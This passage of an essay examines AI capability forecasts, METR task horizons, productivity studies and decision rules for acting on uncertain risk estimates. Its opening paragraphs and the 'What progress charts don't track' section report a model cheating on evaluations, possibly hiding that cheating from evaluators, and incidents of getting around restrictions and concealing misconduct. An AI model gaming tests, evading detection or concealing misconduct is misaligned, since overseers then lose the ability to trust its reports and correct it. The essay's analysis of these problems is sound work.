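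This also complicates comparisons between models. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to stop cheating without making it more capable, its horizon under the usual rule would rise whenever it solved a task honestly instead. Cheating that METR fails to notice counts as success, so a model could also get a longer horizon by hiding its cheating better. The prompts and the wording of the tasks probably also affect how often a model cheats.

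METR found it reassuring that the model's misconduct was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported other examples. It said it could become more worried if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better, and the count alone doesn't show which.

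### From activity to results

Measures of real work are also incomplete. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by 30% and downloads did not rise to match. At the 180% figure, there was about 2.2 times as much coding activity per release as before. Some of the extra activity may have been longer code that did the same job, or the same work divided into smaller pieces. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value too, since they miss tools that companies build for themselves. But anyone who used coding activity as a proxy for useful software would have greatly overestimated AI's effect.

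In a randomised trial METR ran between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected the tools to make them faster. That result is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools and more developers. Developers returning from the first trial were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero.

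METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part in a study that might require them to work without AI. Developers who gained the most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably underestimated the gain. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did in early 2025, though the data are only very weak evidence of how much.

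AI companies can study the work of their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents completed its researchers' tasks without help in 2026:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Curves of the kind METR uses, fitted to these figures, give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below the 11.3 hours that GPT-5.6 Sol got under METR's usual rule, but the growth is still rapid, with a doubling time of about five months. On the same curves, however, the 80% horizon grew by less than a third, from about 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% figures are rough because they lie well outside the range of the data, but they show how the same results can support claims of either rapid or slow progress.

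In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He finds that the gap is growing, and stresses that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's figures support his claims about the current level and reliability, but they don't show that progress on the 50% horizon is slow. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

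### What progress charts don't track

Outsiders depend on AI companies for much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so readers cannot check how METR reached its conclusion.

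Even with full access, evaluators who looked only at capability would miss a lot. A task horizon does not directly measure whether a system stays within the limits set by its developer or user. Staying within those limits can matter more than a few extra hours on the horizon. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get around restrictions and conceal evidence of misconduct.

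Whether a system stays within its authorised scope is harder to measure than whether it succeeds at coding, partly because people rarely write down everything they don't want it to do. Tests also have to be very large to detect rare violations. If a system completes 1,000 independent test runs without breaking a rule, its true rate of violations could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a company that used it for 100,000 tasks a day would have about 300 violations a day. If the system behaves better when it recognises a test, the number could be higher.

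Capability charts also omit how institutions respond, including whether companies pause after an incident and whether governments can make them. Mother Jones reports that rules on independent audits are slowly being developed, and that companies still decide whether to give groups like METR access. OpenAI says the time its researchers spent working on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, with faster growth after an incident in July. That is a useful measure of effort, but it doesn't show whether the work made OpenAI's systems safer.

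Benchmarks and task horizons also leave out who gains power. One company might use advanced AI to dominate its industry, or a small group might use it to seize control of a government, without any unusual change in benchmark scores. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months there will be a disaster that kills very large numbers of people or an overthrow of the government. The magazine calls an overthrow that soon an outlier view even among people who worry about such risks. Task horizons would give very little warning of an overthrow.

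The forecasting surveys have only partly covered authorised scope, what institutions do, and power. In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, the question about OpenAI's autonomy rating comes closest to authorised scope, but it concerns what a model can do, not how often it exceeds its instructions. The same survey's question on public concern doesn't show what institutions do, and its question on revenue is at most a rough guide to power. None of the LEAP forecasts that Todd checked in 2026 deals directly with any of the three subjects. The AI Impacts survey published in 2026 included a direct question about a permanent and severe loss of human power, but the answers don't show what steps the researchers expect would lead to it.

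### Benchmarks for larger questions

Some of these gaps come from how benchmarks are designed. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) argues that a benchmark can start from a large question, such as whether AI can do a whole job or automate AI research. To test whether AI can do a job, for example, the Remote Labor Index takes real projects from freelance websites and has people compare the AI's work with a human's. In another project, Andon Café, an AI agent owns and runs a real café. Epoch AI's EBR-bench has AI play a long board game repeatedly to see whether it learns from experience. So far, the AI has shown little or no improvement.

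These tests are closer to their targets, but they are expensive and produce fewer results. Epoch AI expects that some will be repeated case studies instead of ordinary benchmarks. A forecaster could extend a trend in the share of freelance projects that clients would accept, and would have a fairly good idea of what the result meant. With a case study of one café, she would have to judge how much its success depended on the location, the staff or the menu. Epoch AI's nine questions are all about capability and its drivers. One, on how far the leading developers are ahead of the others, is relevant to who might gain power, but none covers whether systems stay within their authorised scope.

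Epoch AI also asks why scores on different benchmarks rise together. If they reflect one general ability, a trend in coding should help predict progress in other kinds of work, including work that nobody can test easily. But if companies improve each field separately, for example by buying training data for it, the coding trend would be of little use for predicting progress in fields they have neglected. The existing evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated their training on these fields, and software can check the answers. The paper found no speed-up on a fourth measure, but had too little data there to rule one out.

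Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that forecasters who start from current abilities will usually expect too little. In 2013, Frey and Osborne predicted that computers would do best at jobs whose rules a programmer could write down. Soon afterwards, AI systems learned to do many things that nobody could write rules for. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions, which were among the most important uses of AI by 2025.

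Erdil makes the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The estimate assumes that AI can affect 20% of work and that using it is worthwhile for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. Erdil puts the productivity gain on those tasks at about 18%, which gives roughly 0.8% overall. He accepts this as a forecast for slightly better versions of the AI of the time. But the 20% was based on what language models could do then. If they could affect 60% of work and nothing else changed, the gain would be about 2.4%.

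Erdil still trusts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level. For other tasks, he prefers to reason from the resources that the human brain needs. He argues that companies already have enough computing power to match a brain's lifetime of learning, so they lack only a good enough algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 FLOP. He assumes that the computation needed to find another is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 10^30 and 10^45. If developers increase their cumulative total a thousandfold by 2030, they cover three of those 15 orders of magnitude and have a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but then says that the true chance should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

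This calculation doesn't depend on any benchmark, so it avoids the bias towards measurable tasks. But it assumes an even spread across 15 orders of magnitude, and that assumption largely determines the answer. With an upper limit of 10^35, the same reasoning would give 60% before the adjustments. Erdil's examples are a good reason not to treat the useless evaluations that AI systems designed for METR as evidence of a lasting limit. They don't show when the limit will disappear, and an estimate based on the brain's computing power can't predict whether a company will keep its systems within their authorised scope.

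## What a rough forecast is worth to someone who must decide

Suppose a council has to decide whether to grit the roads tonight. Gritting costs £20,000 and would prevent £400,000 worth of crashes if the roads freeze. The council should grit if the chance of ice is above 5%, because 5% of £400,000 is £20,000. A forecast of 20% to 60% is very rough, but it is enough to decide on because the whole range is above 5%.

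In general, a precaution that costs *C* and fully prevents a loss *L* is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds *C*/*L*. This threshold rule assumes that the decision-maker wants the best result on average and has no extra dislike of large losses. The AI experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave median chances of 3% and 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They would use the rule as follows:

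| Cost as a share of the loss | AI experts (3%) | Superforecasters (0.38%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Act | Act |
| 1% | Act | Don't act |
| 5% | Don't act | Don't act |

The difference between the two medians affects the decision only in the middle row. Suppose an official thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. She should use the average, 1.69%, so at a cost of 1% she takes the precaution. If she could first find out which group was right, half the time she would skip the precaution and accept a 0.38% risk instead. That would save her 31% of the precaution's cost on average, so she should be willing to pay up to that much for the answer. In the other two rows she should pay nothing, because both answers lead to the same choice.

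The probability and the cost have to cover the same period. A 3% risk spread evenly over the years to 2100 is about 0.04% a year, so a precaution that protects for only one year would have to cost less than about 0.04% of the loss to be worth taking.

### When the precaution might not work

Few precautions prevent a loss completely. If a precaution removes only a share *e* of the risk, the threshold rises to *C*/(*eL*). For a precaution that removes a fifth of the risk, a cost of even 0.1% of the loss would put the threshold at 0.5%, and the superforecasters would no longer act. At a cost of 1%, the threshold would be 5%, and the experts would no longer act. An error in estimating how well the precaution works therefore matters as much as an equally large error in estimating the risk.

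A precaution can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. If they are right, no estimate of the risk could justify a restriction as a precaution, and a higher estimate might be a reason to avoid one.

The size of the loss causes a different problem. Some people think extinction would be almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. If so, *C*/*L* is close to zero, and nearly any probability justifies nearly any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. They add that the problem remains without counting future people. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million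 expected deaths, which could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. They don't think governments should take such a step based on estimates with no method behind them.

But a very large loss also makes the threshold rule less useful to people who accept it. Every precaution that reduces the risk at all would pass, and a government can't pay for them all. It would have to compare how much each one reduces the risk per pound spent, and it can't work that out from the headline probability of extinction.

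Officials may not know how to act on the headline figure anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep the word for people whose estimate is about a thousand times lower. The precaution is worth taking in every row of the table at 15% and in none at 0.015%.

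### Whether a state may act on numbers it cannot justify

A private investor can bet on a hunch, but Narayanan and Kapoor think a democratic government needs more, because it has to justify its use of power to the people it governs. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So a policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain the probability to the public, and can do so only if the forecaster has explained it.

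Explanation matters most when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls much more on some people than on others. One example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies and researchers who benefit from open models would have to give them up because of a speculative future risk. They could reasonably ask where the 3% came from, and the government could only point to the judgment of the people in the tournament.

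An obvious reply is that the government also relies on an estimate when it does nothing. If it turns down a fully effective precaution that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, it acts as though the risk is below 1%. It can't justify that estimate to the public either, because people who fear AI could reasonably reject it, just as people who like open models could reject a high one.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state needs to justify restricting people's freedom, but not leaving them alone. That is a respectable position, although it works best when people risk only their own money or safety. A company that builds a dangerous AI system also endangers others, who may never have agreed to the risk. Many governments already make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. However, drug companies can do this with trials whose results most people accept, while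 AI companies can't run a trial to test whether a system would cause human extinction.

The asymmetry also affects which errors Narayanan and Kapoor examine. They list reasons why estimates may be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They say estimates may also be too low for other reasons, but leave these out because people use the high estimates to argue for restrictions. This makes sense in a debate about restrictions, but an official who wants the most accurate estimate has to consider errors in both directions.

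Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, are a better basis for policy, and that cheaper policies need less justification. But one of their own examples shows the disadvantage of milestones. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, which the question defined by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition too weak to matter much for policy. A government that used only forecasts it could easily defend would have the lamppost problem of attending to what is easy to measure instead of what matters.

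The legitimacy argument is therefore persuasive against burdensome restrictions justified only by a disputed probability, but much less so against measures that impose little burden, such as making companies report serious incidents.

### Policies with other benefits

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better cybersecurity might be an example, since it would protect hospitals and banks whatever happens with AI. If a policy's other benefits are worth *B*, the threshold falls from *C*/*L* to (*C* − *B*)/*L*. Suppose a policy costs 1% of the loss and would fully prevent it:

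| Share of the cost that other benefits cover | Act if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0% |

In the last row, people can agree on the policy without agreeing on any probability. The superforecasters and the experts would also agree in the row above, since both groups' medians exceed 0.2%. A government can therefore avoid much of the argument about extinction by looking for policies with large side benefits.

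As a strict rule, though, this would exclude too much. A policy whose other benefits covered 90% of its cost would fail the test, although it would be worth having at any risk above 0.1%. Rejecting every such policy means treating the risk as zero. The test also doesn't show whether the policies that pass are enough if the risk is high. Better cybersecurity, for example, might be an excellent investment but do very little to prevent an AI catastrophe.

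### Planning without an agreed probability

Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing how likely it is. In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for advanced AI in the same way. Planners would choose scenarios that are plausible, serious in their consequences and hard to handle, especially without preparation. They would then look for measures that work reasonably well across those scenarios. Language models drafted most of the report, so its recommendations should be judged more on their arguments than on RAND's reputation.

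A choice is robust if it does fairly well in every scenario, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Suppose a government is unsure whether AI will transform the economy early or late, and can wait, train experts and build testing laboratories, or start an emergency programme. These hypothetical figures are the total costs in billions of dollars, including any damage:

| Policy | AI comes early | AI comes late |
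|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 5 |
| Train experts and build laboratories | 40 | 10 |
| Emergency programme | 25 | 30 |

Training experts is not the cheapest choice in any scenario, but it costs at most $15 billion more than the cheapest one, compared with $25 billion for the emergency programme and $75 billion for waiting. It also has the lowest average cost if the chance of early AI is between about 8% and 57%. Karnofsky found estimates from 10% to 50% defensible for transformative AI by 2036, and officials at either end of that range could support training experts.

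Sarma and colleagues suggest several investments that make sense however soon advanced AI comes, including technical expertise within government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums where countries can coordinate. Other policies make sense only on some timelines. A government that imposes strict safety requirements in the near future is assuming that advanced AI will come soon, while one that waits to see how AI affects jobs is assuming that it will come slowly. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state these assumptions openly so that somebody can check them later.

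They also discuss the argument that governments should prepare for early AI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. If AI comes late, a government that prepared early still has its laboratories and trained staff. But money spent on a speculative risk isn't available for present needs. Badly designed rules can also favour large companies over small ones or discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Sarma and colleagues point out that, taken to an extreme, the argument could justify almost any amount of spending.

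Governments also need to know when to change their plans. The RAND report proposes triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. After either event, planners would have to reconsider any scenario in which advanced AI is still a long way off.

But in a later chapter, Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and crossed other thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and none of these led on its own to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI has crossed them. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger leads to a review and leaves the decision open. For example, an agency could promise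 to meet within a month of the event. This is a weak commitment, since the agency could meet and do nothing, but it would at least have to acknowledge the event. The triggers are also proxies, so people could lose control of AI systems even if no trigger is met.

Different policies need different triggers. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so Sarma and colleagues want governments to act on tests of what it can do before it is released. Help for displaced workers can wait until there is evidence of lost jobs, but work on the system for delivering it has to start earlier, because new unemployment benefits and retraining programmes take years to pass into law and set up.

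### Where the probabilities come back

An alien invasion would have serious consequences and be very hard to handle, and no government has prepared for one. Planners still leave it out because they think it is extremely unlikely. Anyone who calls a scenario "plausible" is making a rough probability judgment, even without writing down a number.

A limited budget can force a government to decide which group's forecast to believe. Suppose it can afford only one of two plans that cost the same. The first would save $50 billion in a severe pandemic, which has a 10% chance of happening, so the plan is worth $5 billion on average. The second would save $500 billion in an AI catastrophe, so it is worth $15 billion at the experts' 3% and $1.9 billion at the superforecasters' 0.38%. The government should choose the AI plan if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, which lies between the two groups'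 estimates.

A government also needs probabilities to judge how robust a policy is. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that some leaders of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within one to four years, in which case many of the recommended preparations would not be ready in time. A ten-year programme to train government experts does well if AGI arrives in 2040 or 2050, but very badly if it arrives in 2029. Whether to fund the programme depends on how likely the government thinks the early date is.

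Scenario planning is still useful because it often lets officials answer a much easier question than what the exact probability is. In the table of three policies, they only need to agree that the chance of early AI is between about 8% and 57%. In the choice between two plans, they need to agree on whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 1%, but the best available forecasters disagree about that.

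### Forecasts that depend on the choice

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether they can change it. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give one probability if decision-makers act and another if they don't. The threshold rule depends on the difference between the two. Suppose one forecaster thinks a new safety rule would reduce the risk of a disaster from 20% to 19%, and another thinks it would reduce the risk from 5% to 1%. The second forecaster is much less worried about AI but has four times as much reason to support the safety rule.

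A single number can completely hide the effect of an action. If forecasters expect astronomers to find a large asteroid in time and engineers to deflect it, they will put the chance of a collision close to zero. Cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake, because the risk is low only if the programme goes ahead. With an asteroid, a forecaster can at least work out the risk if nobody acts. It is much less clear what "nobody acts" would mean for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of building a product that people will buy. A forecaster therefore has to say which safety work she assumes will happen anyway.

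Conditional forecasts can also mislead, because governments don't make decisions at random. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will prove hard to control. If it does, she thinks a rule requiring outside tests would reduce the chance of a disaster from 50% to 40%. If AI proves easy to control, the rule would reduce it from 5% to 4%. She also expects the government to notice signs of trouble, so she gives it an 80% chance of adopting the rule if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy.

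| Question | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if AI is hard to control | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of disaster if AI is easy to control | 4% | 5% |
| Chance of disaster if the government tosses a coin to decide on the rule | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| Chance of disaster if the government decides as she expects | 31.9% | 8.9% |

The rule helps in both cases, but the last row makes it look harmful because the government mostly adopts it when AI is already dangerous. Similarly, people who call an ambulance are more likely to die that day than people who don't. The coin-toss row removes this effect and shows the true benefit, a reduction of 3.7 percentage points. The rule is therefore worth adopting if it costs less than 3.7% of the loss.

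The forecaster puts the overall chance of a disaster at about 16%, which an official could not use to decide on the rule. The official should ask what would happen if the government chose by lottery whether to adopt the rule, or ask for the two forecasts based on the evidence available on the day of the decision. Otherwise an honest and accurate answer could lead the official to reject a rule that works.

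### Reasons as well as numbers

Some forecasters complain that their field produces too many probabilities and too few explanations. An official facing an epidemic needs to know how the disease spreads and what would slow it down, and she can't learn either from a forecast that gives a 70% chance of 100,000 cases. Tournaments don't help much, because forecasters have to divide their time among dozens of questions.

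A forecaster's reasons also affect what probability the official should settle on. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has hidden a serious incident, and then three advisers each tell her the chance is 70%. If all three read the same leaked memo, she should say about 70%. If each has separate evidence of equal strength, she should multiply the three odds of 7 to 3, which gives 343 to 27, or about 93%. She can't tell from the three numbers alone which case applies.

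Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and praise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for doing so. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect a number from many researchers and publish the totals. Sarma and colleagues would rather see a clear account of a disagreement than a consensus. An official can act differently if she knows whether experts disagree about the facts, which theory to use, or what matters. More research might settle a disagreement about facts, but one about values is for politicians and voters to decide.

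But a good explanation can be too persuasive. A detailed story such as *AI 2027* shows readers how events might unfold, but sceptics object that a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance, given the ones before, have only a 35% chance of all happening. Without the numbers, a reader who found every step convincing could miss this. Explanations also can't be scored for accuracy, so a forecaster who gave only explanations could never build a track record. Officials need both explanations and numbers, although most published forecasts would gain more from better explanations than from more precise numbers.

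### When a short-range forecast is enough

An official who can change her mind later may not need a long-range forecast. In an example from *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a research summary by the American Economic Association, farmers have to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't switch if the weather turns bad, so they need a good forecast for the whole season. A town adapting to a changing climate, by contrast, can adjust its plans every few years as new forecasts arrive.

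*Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2018) uses a mathematical model to compare the value of short- and long-range forecasts. In each period, a decision-maker chooses a setting, such as a level of production or flood protection. She loses more the further her setting is from what conditions require, and she also pays to change it. Both costs grow with the square of the distance, so a single change of four units costs 16 times as much as a change of one unit, while four separate changes of one unit cost only four times as much. She therefore has a reason to want early warning, which lets her adjust gradually.

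Each period, she receives new forecasts for all later periods. Her best setting is a weighted average of her current setting and the conditions she expects now and in the future, with less weight on later periods. If she loses nothing by changing her setting, she can ignore the future and adjust to each period's conditions. The more she loses by changing, the more she has to plan ahead.

To see which forecasts matter most, Millner and Heyen gave an imaginary decision-maker a budget of accuracy to divide among forecasts of different ranges. When they ignored the fact that later forecasts can correct earlier ones, long-range forecasts often looked the most valuable, because the distant future is the most uncertain. When they accounted for these corrections, she put most of the budget into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into anything more than ten periods ahead, even when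 changes were expensive. A period could be a day or a year, depending on how often new forecasts arrive.

This is good news for anyone who doubts long-range forecasts, which have a mixed record. A company deciding how many programmers to hire might do well with a reliable forecast of what AI will be able to do next year, updated every few months. Millner and Heyen also point out that better measurements of current conditions can often improve short-range forecasts, while long-range ones may need new science. That supports spending money on monitoring AI, as long as the measurements are relevant to what is being forecast.

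The result doesn't apply well to catastrophes. Millner and Heyen assume that a mistake of a given size does the same harm whatever the conditions, and that the decision-maker is too small to change those conditions. They think this fits a town adapting to climate change but not the world's efforts to limit it. Neither assumption holds for an AI catastrophe. One mistake could be far worse than all the others, and if it caused extinction, nobody could adjust afterwards. Governments can also affect how companies develop AI. A short-range forecast also has to arrive early enough to be useful. If a government needs three years to pass a law and set up an agency, a rough forecast five years ahead would help it more than a reliable warning six months ahead.

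### When people react to the forecast

A forecast about AI, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts, because companies and governments read it and respond. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry came to use it as a planning target, which is partly why it proved accurate. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up.

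Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon could affect when it arrives. They attract investors and talented researchers, which may speed its arrival, but they could also encourage governments to regulate sooner, which may delay it. A shared expectation can be useful if it helps people coordinate safety research. But Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks, so they may make the same mistakes and then act on them together.

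A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose the risk of an AI disaster is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast, and every percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough action to reduce the risk by half a point. A forecaster who publishes 20% brings the risk down to 10%, half what she forecast. The only forecast that stays accurate after people have read it is about 13.3%, but publishing it would leave the public at greater risk than publishing 20%.

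She therefore has a reason to exaggerate if she cares more about preventing a disaster than about her record. Exaggerating might work once, but if officials came to expect it, they would discount her warnings, and even an honest 20% would prompt less action than before. Exaggerating would also confirm the suspicion that people who worry about AI inflate their numbers.

Conditional forecasts avoid most of this conflict. She can say that the risk is 20% if the government does nothing and 10% if it takes particular measures, and both statements can remain true however officials respond. If they take the measures and no disaster follows, critics may call the warning a false alarm. One outcome can't show whether the critics are right, and nobody will be able to score the 20% forecast, since the government acted.
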